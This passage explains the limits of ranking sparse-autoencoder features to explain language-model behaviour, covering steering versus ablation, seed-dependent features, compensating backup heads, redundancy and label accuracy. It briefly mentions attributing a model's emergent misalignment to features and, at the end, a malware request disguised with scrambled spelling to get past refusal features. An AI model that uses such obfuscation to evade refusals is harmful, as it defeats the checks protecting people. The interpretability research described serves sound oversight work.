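Successful steering does not by itself show that the feature explains the original behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, distinguishes sufficiency from necessity. Adding a feature's direction can show that it is sufficient to produce a behaviour in some context, but may bypass the computation that would normally switch the feature on. Removing the feature checks whether the behaviour needs it under the conditions tested.

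Earlier research found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that tends to be active on names the model doesn't know, and showed that raising its activation makes the model decline to answer. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) reproduced this effect. On 400 questions about unknown entities, the model declined 33% of the time normally and 79% of the time when they raised the feature's activation.

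They then set the feature near the 95th percentile of its usual activations at the last token of the name, which raised the rate by only 1.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it at the same token above any value they had observed without editing raised the rate by 12 points. The original steering edited more tokens, which may explain why its effect was larger still. A feature can therefore have a large effect when forced above its usual range, even though its normal activations hardly affect the answer.

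Che and Li's main test uses pairs of questions, one about an unknown entity and one about a known one. "Installation" copies the feature's activation from the unknown case into the known case and measures how much more often the model declines. "Removal" copies the other way and measures how much less often it declines. They divide both results by the natural difference in how often the model declines the two sets of questions, 27.7 percentage points for Gemma, so a score of 1 would mean the feature accounts for the whole difference. They run the same tests on directions fitted to separate known from unknown entities and a set of features for matching verbs to singular or plural subjects.

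| What they edited | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature (Gemma) | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known-entity feature (Gemma) | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Known–unknown direction (Gemma) | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Known–unknown direction (Llama) | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 147 verb-agreement features (Pythia) | 0.95 | 0.95 |

None of the effects of the two single features was clearly different from zero. The verb-agreement features show that SAE features can pass this test, despite the low scores elsewhere. But that result used 147 features at six places in a very small model, so it isn't evidence that any one of them would be enough.

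In the Llama result, copying in a direction's natural value nearly reproduces the behaviour, but removing it barely changes the behaviour. So a direction's ability to produce a behaviour, even at a natural strength, doesn't show that the model depended on it. The low removal score also doesn't prove that the direction contributed nothing, because something else in the model may carry the same information, or later layers may compensate for the edit.

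In the OpenAI experiments, many features on the attribution list could steer the model, and they can't all be the main cause of the misalignment. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, call this underdetermination, meaning that several distinct features can influence the same behaviour and there is no principled way to tell which is the true cause. Suppressing a feature in the misaligned model is more informative about the original behaviour than increasing its activation in a well-behaved one, provided the suppression doesn't push the feature far below its natural range. Setting the feature to zero usually avoids this problem.

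Raising the greeting feature from 8.0 to 80 in the spam email would therefore explain little, even if the model became more confident in its "spam" verdict. A more informative test would be to copy the greeting activation from a similar legitimate email into the spam email and see whether the verdict changes.

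## Does ranking by causal effect solve the problem?

Features can instead be ranked by estimated causal effect, and these estimates predict the results of interventions far better than observation does. For features whose removal changed the output, Guo and colleagues found that gradients predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear probe, which regresses the output on a feature's activation across prompts, was correct in 17% to 35%. The probe did worse than a coin toss, probably because it uses only the activation at the last token and so predicts no change for features that are inactive there.

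Predicting what happens when a feature is removed doesn't necessarily identify the reasons for an answer. Removing a feature can have a large effect because of an accident in the SAE's training, while removing one that did support the answer can have no effect because something else would have led to the same answer.

### Top features that don't recur

The features with the largest ablation effects often depend on the seed, the random starting point of the SAE's training. Ideally, the features that matter most to a model would turn up in every SAE trained on the same data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, by Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan, examines how common this seed dependence is and why it happens.

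Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs at the middle layer of ten language models, with at least two seeds per model. They ranked features by how much setting each one to zero worsened the model's next-token predictions, averaged over many texts. They counted a feature as shared if an SAE from another seed had a feature with a similar direction, meaning a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 is the same direction and 0 is perpendicular.

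In five models (GPT-2, Qwen 2.5 7B and three sizes of Pythia), an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another training run. Of 50 features picked at random, only 19 to 27 would have no match. The unmatched features are concentrated at the top of the ranking, which is the part people read. In the largest Pythia model, 4% of the top 50 features had a match, compared with 71.6% of the top 300 and 62.4% of the whole dictionary.

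### How removing one feature breaks a cancellation

Delisle and Tan trace the problem to massive activations, unusually large values in a few entries of the model's vectors at a few tokens. Early layers produce these values, which cause other tokens to attend to the tokens where they occur. Because they are so large, most of the variation between vectors lies along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). In the middle layers of the ten models, PC1 accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. An SAE that minimises squared error must therefore reconstruct PC1 accurately, but it can do so in many ways.

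Suppose the state has three entries, PC1 is the first of them, and the SAE has to rebuild (12, 0, 0). It could use one feature with direction (1, 0, 0) and an activation of 12. It could also use two features, each with an activation of 10:

10 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 10 × (0.6, −0.8, 0) = (12, 0, 0)

The parts outside PC1 cancel. Another training run could produce the features (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8), which rebuild the state equally well. Every feature from one run has a cosine of 0.36 with every feature from the other, so none of them would count as shared. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many TopK SAEs can rebuild an isolated component like this one without error. They call the features that divide up PC1 "tiles".

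Setting one of the first pair to zero changes the rebuilt state to (6, −8, 0) or (6, 8, 0). This halves the PC1 component but also adds a large component in a direction where the model had none. Later layers then receive a signal that the model never produced, so the predictions get worse. The ablation measures this damage correctly, but much of the damage comes from breaking a cancellation inside the SAE. Keeping the reconstruction error in place doesn't help, because removing the feature still moves the state by the same vector.

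If this explanation is right, most of the damage should come from the part of each feature that lies outside PC1. Delisle and Tan removed only that part from each of the top 50 features, leaving the rebuilt PC1 intact. This reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage in four of the affected models. A result from GPT-2 also supports the explanation. Simultaneously removing 455 features that lean towards PC1 raised the prediction loss by 2.39, while the individual effects of the top 50 features, most of which are among the 455, add up to 4.83.

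The two Gemma 2 models didn't show the problem. PC1 accounts for less of their variance (78% and 70%), and about 90% of their top 50 features had a match, compared with 58% of the whole dictionary. Across the ten models, fewer of the top features recurred when PC1 accounted for more of the variance (a correlation of −0.93).

Switching from ablation to attribution doesn't fix the ranking. When Delisle and Tan ranked features by the sum of their absolute attributions, 12.5% of the top 50 had a match in GPT-2 and none did in Qwen. Even in the Gemma models, only 45.5% and 16% had a match, below the rate for their whole dictionaries. Activation rankings probably have the same problem at some tokens. At tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in the SAEs for GPT-2, Qwen and one Pythia model leaned towards PC1, so these features would make up almost all of an activation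 ranking.

### Three ways to get a more stable ranking

One fix is to add an L1 penalty on activations to the TopK training. In the example above, the activations of the two tiles sum to 20, while the single aligned feature has an activation of only 12, so the penalty favours the single feature. In GPT-2, the penalty raised the share of the top 50 features with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active features and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. But 73% of the top 50 were still only partly aligned with PC1, so the penalty didn't work quite as the example suggests. Different runs had mostly learned the same partly aligned features. Because L1 penalties cause shrinkage, this fix may also make the activation sizes less accurate.

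Another option, which requires training a new SAE, is to subtract PC1 from the model's vectors before training and add it back to the SAE's output. In the models that had the problem, this raised the share of top features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

The easiest fix for an existing SAE is to filter its features. Delisle and Tan dropped every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 was at least 0.01, which removed 0.7% to 3.9% of the features in use. Of the 50 highest-ranked features that remained, 77.5% to 96% had a match. In GPT-2, the average effect of the top 50 fell from 0.097 to 0.013, so the top features had looked about seven times as important before filtering as after it.

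The filter also made the ranking more useful in GPT-2, Pythia 1.4B and Qwen. Delisle and Tan chose features from the top 50 and edited them to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". With the unfiltered ranking, the edits never switched the preference in these three models. With the filter, they switched it 9.0%, 31.9% and 4.2% of the time, respectively. In Gemma 2 2B, they switched it about 64% of the time with or without the filter.

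These results describe average damage to predictions over many texts. Nobody seems to have checked how often tiles top a ranking by effect on a single decision, measured by a logit difference. Pushing the state in an unnatural direction could make predictions worse in general but have little effect on the choice between "spam" and "not spam". Some published SAEs also rescale the model's vectors or leave out extreme ones before training, which reduces the influence of PC1.

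A matching direction doesn't guarantee a matching effect either. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this on two image models. Li removed a feature, separately removed its partner from another seed's SAE, and compared the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the change from removing the original feature. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the size of the SAE, and none passed when Li shuffled the partners. Some failures are unsurprising because Li gave every feature a partner, including features with no close counterpart.

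### When other parts of the network compensate

Ablation can also understate a feature's role. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer in a language model can cause another to increase its effect to compensate. It also raises the question of which layer is then responsible, the one that originally had the effect or the one that takes over. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of compensation in the later layers of several models, and describes it as imperfect and noisy.

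The best-studied case is how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, which are units within an attention layer, help write the correct name, "Mary", to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the logit difference between the names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together.

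If a backup head does nothing until it is needed, its effect in the intact model is zero, just like an irrelevant head's. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, and rank heads by the increase. This ranking put a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best attribution method applied to the intact model. However, the method requires already knowing which heads to remove.

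Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that backups switch on. They studied four models that judge statements true or false, and gradually changed the signal in the one or two most influential neurons. If backups switched on, other units would respond suddenly once the signal had fallen far enough. Instead, 68 of the 81 later units they tested responded roughly in proportion to the change, and 52 of these worked against the main signal. On this account, the units oppose the signal all the time, and removing the signal also removes the opposition.

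The two accounts have different implications for an effect ranking. Suppose "requests for money" adds 3.0 to the spam score, and a later unit always subtracts 60% of whatever the feature adds. Removing the feature lowers the score by only 1.2, which accurately measures its net effect on this email. With a dormant backup, a small effect is much more misleading, because the computation that makes it small runs only when the feature is removed, so it played no part in the email's original score.

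It isn't clear which account is more often right. Ahmad and colleagues mainly studied one task and chose units whose outputs clearly relate to truth or falsity. On the GPT-2 name task, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted their account. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched four models for replacements after removing the components it had identified as necessary for a task. It found no strong, compact backup, but it didn't rule out redundancy spread across many parts of the network.

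### Name features in GPT-2

The evidence on compensation so far concerns attention heads and neurons. *From Correlation to Cause*, a May 2026 study by Caleb Munigety, an independent researcher, examines SAE features on the same name task. Munigety trained a small SAE with 1,024 features on the last token's vector at layer 9. For each of 16 names, the SAE had a feature that was strongly active when the name was the right answer and much less active when it was the wrong one. Removing 15 of these features together left GPT-2 correct on 98% of prompts and lowered the average logit difference only from 3.71 to 3.33. Munigety concludes that the network has redundant pathways.

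This is weaker evidence of redundancy than it looks, because each feature mainly matters when its own name is the answer. The ten most selective features belong to ten different names. If the 16 names are equally common and nothing compensates for the removed features, removing all ten should affect ten prompts in 16 by about 0.67 each, lowering the average by 0.42. The actual drop was 0.39. The experiment does show that no single name feature accounts for most of the model's preference, even on prompts where its name is the answer. The rest of the preference could come from backups, other features, or later layers that read the name directly from earlier in the sentence.

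Munigety also compared each feature's ablation effect with its selectivity, defined as the feature's average activation when its name is the right answer divided by its average when the name is the wrong one. The correlation was −0.56, so more selective features tended to have smaller effects. For example, the "Sid" feature had a ratio of 321 and an effect of 0.34, while the "Jane" feature had a ratio of 19 and an effect of 1.16. But there were only ten features, and a correlation of that size would arise about 9% of the time if there were no relationship. The ratio also doesn't measure activation strength, since it becomes huge whenever the second average is close to zero. The result is a reason not to assume that the most selective features matter most, but it provides little evidence about activation rankings.

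An effect ranking may change with the wording of a prompt even when the activations hardly do. When Munigety changed the sentences to a form like "it was John who handed a drink to", the name features stayed nearly as active as before, but their average ablation effect fell from 0.89 to 0.42. For "Sid", it fell from 0.85 to 0.08. This is one author's study of a small model and a single task, with about twenty minutes of computing in total, so the numbers may not carry over to larger models.

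### Two sufficient reasons, each with an effect of zero

Effects can also mislead when two features lead to the same result. Suppose the spam email has an active feature for "requests for money" and another for "suspicious links", and either is enough for the model to say "spam". Let a and b equal 1 when the features are active and 0 when they aren't. The spam score could then be:

score = a + b − ab

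*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) uses this formula, a logical OR, as its toy model.

| Features left active | Score |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only "requests for money" | 1 |
| Only "suspicious links" | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing either feature alone changes nothing, so both have an ablation effect of zero. Their attributions are zero too, because the score's sensitivity to a is 1 − b, which is zero when b is 1. If the greeting had even a slight effect, an effect ranking would put it above both. An activation ranking would be more helpful here because it would at least list the two features that led to the verdict.

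The opposite happens if the model outputs "spam" only when both features are active, so that the score is ab. Removing either feature then lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each has an effect of 1, and the effects add up to twice the score.

Researchers have found that removing components together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. Removing the name heads together with their backups did more damage than that sum. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports the reverse for SAE features in a model of biological cells, where removing two features from the same biological pathway had less effect than the sum in all 20 pairs tested. The paper calls this redundancy, although a smaller combined effect is closer to what would happen if the model needed both features.

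The result also depends on whether you remove a component from a normal run or restore it in an altered one. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) tested both on each attention head in the name task. They replaced the head's output in the normal run with its output on a prompt with different names, then made the opposite swap. For one of the three main name heads, the first swap lowered the logit difference by 0.29, while the second raised it by 2.58. The head ranks 12th by one measure and first by the other. They prove the gap vanishes if later layers respond linearly between the two runs. It also tends to be small when the two inputs are very similar, which is a reason to compare a spam email with a minimally edited version of itself.

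### Averaging over combinations

Shapley values are the standard way to share out credit when effects interact. You imagine adding the features one at a time, record how much each one changes the score when it is added, and average over every possible order. In the OR example, "requests for money" raises the score by 1 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The same goes for "suspicious links", and the two values add up to the score of 1. For d features:

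φᵢ = (1/d!) Σ_π [v(Bᵢ and i) − v(Bᵢ)]

Here π is an order, Bᵢ is the set of features before feature i in that order, and v is the score when only the given features are active.

The main drawback of Shapley values is the amount of computation they require. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that exact values for d features require 2^d evaluations of v. With three features, that is eight runs of the model. With 50 active features at one token, it is about a million billion. The averages also can't show whether one feature would have been enough, because each feature again gets 0.5 when the model needs both.

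Testing a sample of the combinations takes much less compute than testing all of them. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) took the 16 most active features at one token of each prompt and ran the model 384 times, each time leaving a random subset of them in place. They used 256 of the runs to fit a formula in which each feature adds a fixed amount, then tested it on the other 128. Across 18 pairings of a model with a task, the formula ranked the unseen subsets almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Adding a term for each pair of features raised the average correlation to 0.996.

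This suggests that strong interactions are uncommon among the most active features. For comparison, addition would leave a third of the variance unexplained in the OR example. When Mistral 7B matched verbs to their subjects, the median was about 2%. Interactions mattered more when Ma and colleagues combined features to steer a model. Including pair terms raised the rank correlation from 0.587 to 0.779.

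The result only partly supports ordinary ablation, because the fitted amounts are averages over runs in which about half of the other features are missing. In the OR example, that average is 0.5 for each feature, while the ordinary ablation effect is zero. A model's behaviour can therefore be close to additive in this sense even if removing one feature at a time ranks some features wrongly. The test also covers only the 16 most active features, so it can't detect interactions with weaker ones.

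### Removing features in groups

Removing several features together is simpler, since each group takes only one extra run of the model. In one group ablation from *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removing nine selected features cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing matched random sets left it at 93.6% on average. This is good evidence that the group matters, but it doesn't show how much each feature contributes.

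It is hard to choose which features to remove together, because fifty features make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Choosing the features with the largest individual effects would miss both features in the OR example. Labels may be a better guide in such cases. For instance, you could remove every feature related to fraud at once. You could also remove the top features and then measure the others again, as Gong and colleagues do, but this also misses the OR pair if neither feature is in the group you remove first.

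### Which faults effect rankings avoid

Effect rankings are better overall than activation rankings for explaining a decision because they take the output into account. They don't depend on arbitrary units, they can show which features count against an answer, and they can separate features that matter for a particular choice from those that are merely active.

Rankings by causal effect and by activation strength share the faults that come from the SAE. Both can include only the features that the SAE learned and kept, both can change if someone retrains the SAE, and both can give high ranks to features that mostly rebuild PC1.

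Redundancy is a problem only for rankings by effect. A feature can be strongly active and relevant to the answer, yet removing it can have no effect because another feature is sufficient. If "requests for money" has a high activation and an effect near zero, it may be irrelevant to the verdict or it may have a substitute. Removing it together with its likely substitutes can help distinguish the two cases.

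## What does a short list of labelled features leave out?

Even in the right order, a list of ten labelled features covers only a small part of what a model computes on an input. Many labels also describe their features poorly.

### Features below the cut

A short list can leave out thousands of features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used an SAE at every layer of a language model, with about 100 features active per token, and compared each prompt with an altered version. Across the layers, between 10,700 and 31,100 features per example had a nonzero attribution.

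Most unlisted features probably have tiny effects. When *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) related a model's grammar judgements to its SAE features, 82.2% of the coefficients were below 0.01 and five features clearly dominated. Some of that concentration arises because the method favours solutions with few features. Small effects can also add up. If ten listed features each add 0.3 to the logit difference and 200 unlisted ones each add 0.01, the list omits 2.0 of the total 5.0.

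The SAE's own cutoff can also exclude features. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that features in TopK SAEs, especially rare ones, can drop out when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. A feature's distance from the cutoff helps predict whether it will. If "requests for money" only just makes the top k on the spam email, a paraphrase of the same request could remove it from the list.

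### Expected features that don't appear

An SAE may miss rare features as well as those with small activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data built from known features, some much more common than others. All four designs accounted for 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the true features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. They captured almost only the most frequent features. If SAEs for language models behave similarly, an SAE may have no feature for an unusual kind of scam, even if the model recognises it clearly.

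A list can also omit a concept that matters as much as one it includes, because the SAE may have no feature for it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied the GPT-2 name task. One attention head uses both the correct name and the repeated, incorrect one, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. SAEs trained on the task's own sentences learned clear features for the correct names but few for the repeated ones, an effect the researchers call occlusion. The vectors for the correct names were slightly longer, and shortening them led the SAEs to learn more features for the repeated names.

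In other cases, a feature's inactivity is part of the explanation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how features for well-known people and things suppress "can't answer" features in Anthropic's models. To explain why a model invented a fact, we need to know what kept the "can't answer" features inactive, but a list of active features can't include them. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin", which works only if someone already suspects which comparison to make.

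### Features for and against the answer

Labels don't show whether a feature raises or lowers an answer's score. Ameisen and colleagues gave a small 18-layer model the text "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The sport features raised the scores of "basketball", "football" and other sports, while the basketball features raised the score of "basketball" and lowered that of "football". A list would make "sport" and "basketball" look like similar reasons for the answer, although the basketball features do much more to explain why the model preferred basketball to football. On the spam list, the label "known sender" is even more misleading, because that feature counts against the verdict.

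### Whatever the SAE fails to rebuild

The reconstruction error has no label, so it never appears on the list. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the share of variance the SAEs did not explain ranged from 6% at the first layer to 53% at layer 22, where even a complete list of active features would leave out about half of the variation in the model's state.

These percentages don't show how much the missing part matters to the output, as He and colleagues point out about reconstruction scores in general. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, measured this directly by replacing the state at one layer of Llama 3 8B with the SAE's reconstruction. The altered model's most likely next token matched the original's 0.8% of the time at layer 4 and 67% of the time at layer 30. The early reconstructions were less accurate, and later layers amplified their errors.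 Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept the 64 largest activations in every SAE, whatever rule it had been trained with, which may have made some reconstructions worse. GPT-2 Small showed much less difference between layers.

### Other layers and the links between features

A list from one SAE covers one layer, but Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *circuit-tracer* that features at many layers usually drive a model's behaviour. For example, Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". Some features respond to the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Others, from layer 13 onwards, promote the answer one piece at a time, and the researchers labelled these "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG". A list would mostly describe the prompt if it came from an early layer and the answer if it came from a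 late one.

Combining the lists from every layer still wouldn't show how the features connect. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one group of features computes the sum's last digit, 5, while another estimates its rough size. Later features combine the two results into 95. A flat list might contain "numbers ending in 6", "numbers near 30" and "sums near 92" without showing that they belong to separate calculations. Ameisen and colleagues confirmed the separation by suppressing the features for the final 6. The model then answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the wrong last digit.

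### One concept divided among several features

Feature splitting means that a concept with one feature in a small SAE has several in a larger one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found separate features for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". In the acronym example, three features were active on "Digital", each for different spellings or contexts, although only its first letter, D, mattered.

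Splitting can push an important concept down the ranking. Suppose a larger SAE replaces "requests for money" in the spam example with four features that have nearly the same decoder direction:

| Feature | Activation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| "greeting phrases" | 8.0 | 0.40 |
| "known sender" | 1.0 | −2.00 |
| "bank transfers" | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| "gift cards" | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| "unpaid invoices" | 0.7 | 0.28 |
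| "urgent payments" | 0.6 | 0.24 |

The four money features add up to an activation of 3.0 and an attribution of 1.2, the same as the original feature. But each one now ranks below "known sender" by activation and below the greeting as a reason for "spam", although together they contribute three times as much to "spam" as the greeting does. A list of the two most active features would leave out the request for money.

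Grouping related features and adding their effects would fix this, but someone has to decide which features belong together. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried covered every case. They acknowledge that manual grouping takes a lot of work and probably loses information.

Sometimes a concept is split among features that are active on different inputs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Makelov and colleagues found that SAEs split a simple two-way distinction, which of two names comes first in a sentence, among ten or more features with no clear meaning. Splitting may do little harm to a list for one input, where a single feature can have the concept's full effect, but it is more of a problem for averages over many inputs, where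 each of these features looks minor.

### General features that specific ones replace

In feature absorption, a feature that seems to track a general concept is inactive on some examples because a more specific feature represents the concept instead. Chanin and colleagues describe a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active on most words starting with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word is active instead. Compared with the first feature, the "short" feature's direction is only about a fifth as closely aligned with the "starts with S" direction, but its activation is about five times as large, so it adds a similar amount of first-letter information. Removing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect when the model had to name the word's first letter. The effect disappeared when the researchers took out the part of the feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction.

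Absorption happens because SAE training rewards having few active features. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length one, and both are present with strength 1. Two separate features would need a total activation of 2. One feature pointing halfway between them could rebuild the same state with an activation of √2, about 1.41. The combined feature therefore incurs a smaller L1 penalty, and it takes up only one place in a TopK SAE instead of two. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones.

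On the word "short", an effect ranking would put the right feature first, but a reader couldn't tell from that feature's label why it helps with spelling. Similarly, a "requests for money" feature could be inactive on an email asking for gift cards because a "gift cards" feature had absorbed it.

A reader can't reliably fill these gaps by assuming that every specific feature implies a general one. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined 7,067 absorbing features and found that none was active only where the general feature should be. They overlapped with the general feature, and each accounted for only about 1% of the tokens that the general feature missed. Some misses weren't absorption, because no other feature was active in the general feature's place.

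The opposite can also happen, with a general feature replacing several specific ones. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculates when this is worthwhile for an SAE that pays a cost λ for each active feature. Suppose that k related concepts are present and that α measures how far each differs from what they share. Representing them separately costs kλ. Representing only what they share costs λ plus a reconstruction error of kα², which is cheaper when:

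λ > α²k / (k − 1)

The threshold is 2α² with two concepts and about 1.33α² with four, so the specific features are easier to lose when more of them are present. An email about apples, bananas and pears might then activate only a "fruit" feature.

### Testing whether a list is enough

A list is sufficient if the model still gives its answer when only the listed features remain. It is necessary if the model loses the answer when they are removed. Marks and colleagues put both tests on one scale. Let m(full) be the logit difference in a normal run, m(none) the difference with every feature ablated, and m(kept) the difference with only the listed features left:

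faithfulness = (m(kept) − m(none)) / (m(full) − m(none))

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the normal run, 0 with no features and 3.0 with only the ten listed features. The list then has a faithfulness of 0.75. The second test, called completeness, applies the same formula after removing the ten features and keeping the rest. If the logit difference is then 1.0, the score is 0.25 (lower is better). Both scores can be high if the model has redundant ways of reaching the answer, so a list can be sufficient without being necessary.

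If the reconstruction error is left in place during the sufficiency test, it may supply information that the listed features lack. But Marks and colleagues found that removing the error from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. They also eliminated the model's performance by ablating only a few features while keeping all the errors in place, which is stronger evidence that those features were necessary.

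In tests by Marks and colleagues on matching verbs to subjects, fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took around 1,500 neurons to account for half. Arora and colleagues have since argued that small sets of neurons can work well too, so this may not be an advantage specific to SAE features. Still, the lists people usually read are much shorter than 100 features. Marks and colleagues also chose the features by estimated effect, from several parts of the model, and left the first two layers out of the test. The ten most active features from a single layer would probably do much worse.

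In a version of the tests that takes interpretations into account, Makelov and colleagues identified features that closely matched a describable property of the sentence, such as which name was repeated, and then either kept only those features or removed them. For SAEs trained on the name task, keeping only those features often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them often destroyed much of it. That is encouraging for labelled lists, but SAEs trained on general text, the kind behind most public lists, rebuilt the relevant states notably less well. Changing one property of the sentence with these SAEs often required editing 32 or more features, compared with a single swap for features the researchers had built specifically for the task.

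Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's certification framework asks whether an SAE as a whole preserves a model's predictions. It puts an upper limit on the original model's average prediction loss by adding up three quantities, plus a margin for sampling error:

- the loss when the model runs on the SAE's reconstruction;
- the average change in loss that the reconstruction causes;
- an allowance for inputs that need features outside a chosen pool.

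The SAE passes if this limit is lower than the loss from guessing every token with equal probability. At layer 30 of Llama 3 8B, the limit was 8.24 bits per token, compared with 16.97 for guessing and a measured loss of 5.30 for the original model. At the four tested layers between 4 and 16, the SAE would fail even with unlimited test data.

Passing is weak evidence for a short list, because the pools in the main tests contained 98% to 99.7% of the dictionary. Failing is more informative, because if all of an SAE's features together preserve the model's predictions poorly, ten of them are unlikely to explain an answer well.

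### How accurate are the labels?

Readers see labels rather than vectors. One way to check a label is to write new texts that fit it and see whether they activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* did this for three models at two layers each. Texts based on Neuronpedia's default labels activated the feature only 16% to 38% of the time. The rate was 19% to 56% with labels from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 27% to 58% with labels from the paper's own specially trained labellers.

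Many of the failures come from labels that are too broad. One feature in Gemma 2 9B responds to code and comments about the Dart programming language. A text written to fit its default label, which described coding syntax and web development, gave an activation of zero. A text written to fit a label that mentioned Dart gave an activation of 135.5, above the feature's recorded maximum of 80.6. Broad labels can also make different features look alike. Two features with dissimilar directions both had labels beginning "Technical terms related to", although one responds to web page styling and the other to code for setting up databases.

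A label may fail a test because the feature itself is unreliable. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without using labels. They showed a language model texts that activate a feature, asked it to write similar ones, and measured how often the feature was active on the new texts. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. People reviewed a sample of the new texts that didn't activate the feature and judged 79% of them indistinguishable from texts that do, close to the 83% for texts that do activate it.

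About 6% of these easily described features often miss cases that they appear to cover. The true share could be higher, because the study excluded nearly four-fifths of the features it sampled, including rare features and those that needed more context. Larger SAEs also had less reliable features on average. When Tian and colleagues added automatic labels to the instructions, the new texts became less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

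*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes bad labels from bad features. Three interpretability researchers each used the paper's tool to examine a Gemma 2 9B SAE with 16,384 features, comparing three automatic labels per feature with 20 texts that activate it. Each researcher assigned final categories to about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. This classed 45% to 51% of features as well explained.

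Most of the other features were "noisy", with no coherent pattern for a label to describe. Labels that missed a pattern in the spelling or form of the text made up 0.4% to 7% of the total, and labels that missed the text's context, such as topic or tone, made up 1.5% to 4.5%. The tool also revealed a feature that is active on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature. Each label looked accurate until one of the researchers compared the two features.

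The percentages are rough. Kim and colleagues checked the categories against a reference set that one of them had labelled with help from Claude. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers' judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set contained many difficult cases, which probably lowered the scores. All three researchers still found noisy features to be the most common problem, so better labelling alone may not make the lists reliable.

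### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs try to restore the missing layers and links. Ameisen and colleagues build them with cross-layer transcoders instead of SAEs. Each feature reads the state at one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones. The graph's nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the possible answers and the reconstruction errors. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight:

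edge weight = activation of s × strength of the connection from s to t

The edges leading into a feature add up to the value that determines whether it is active. Edges can be negative, so the graph can show that the basketball features count against "football". Ameisen and colleagues also found that a feature's total influence in the graph, including its influence through other features, predicted the effect of ablating it significantly better than the size of its activation did.

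A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the researchers prune it. They measure what remains with a completeness score, the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of errors. Unlike in the earlier test, higher is better here. Pruned nodes count as errors. For one acronym prompt, stronger pruning gave these results:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
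|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph small enough to read therefore leaves out a lot. Error nodes influence other nodes, but the graph doesn't show where the errors come from. In one example, the model refused a request for malware that a user had disguised with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features.

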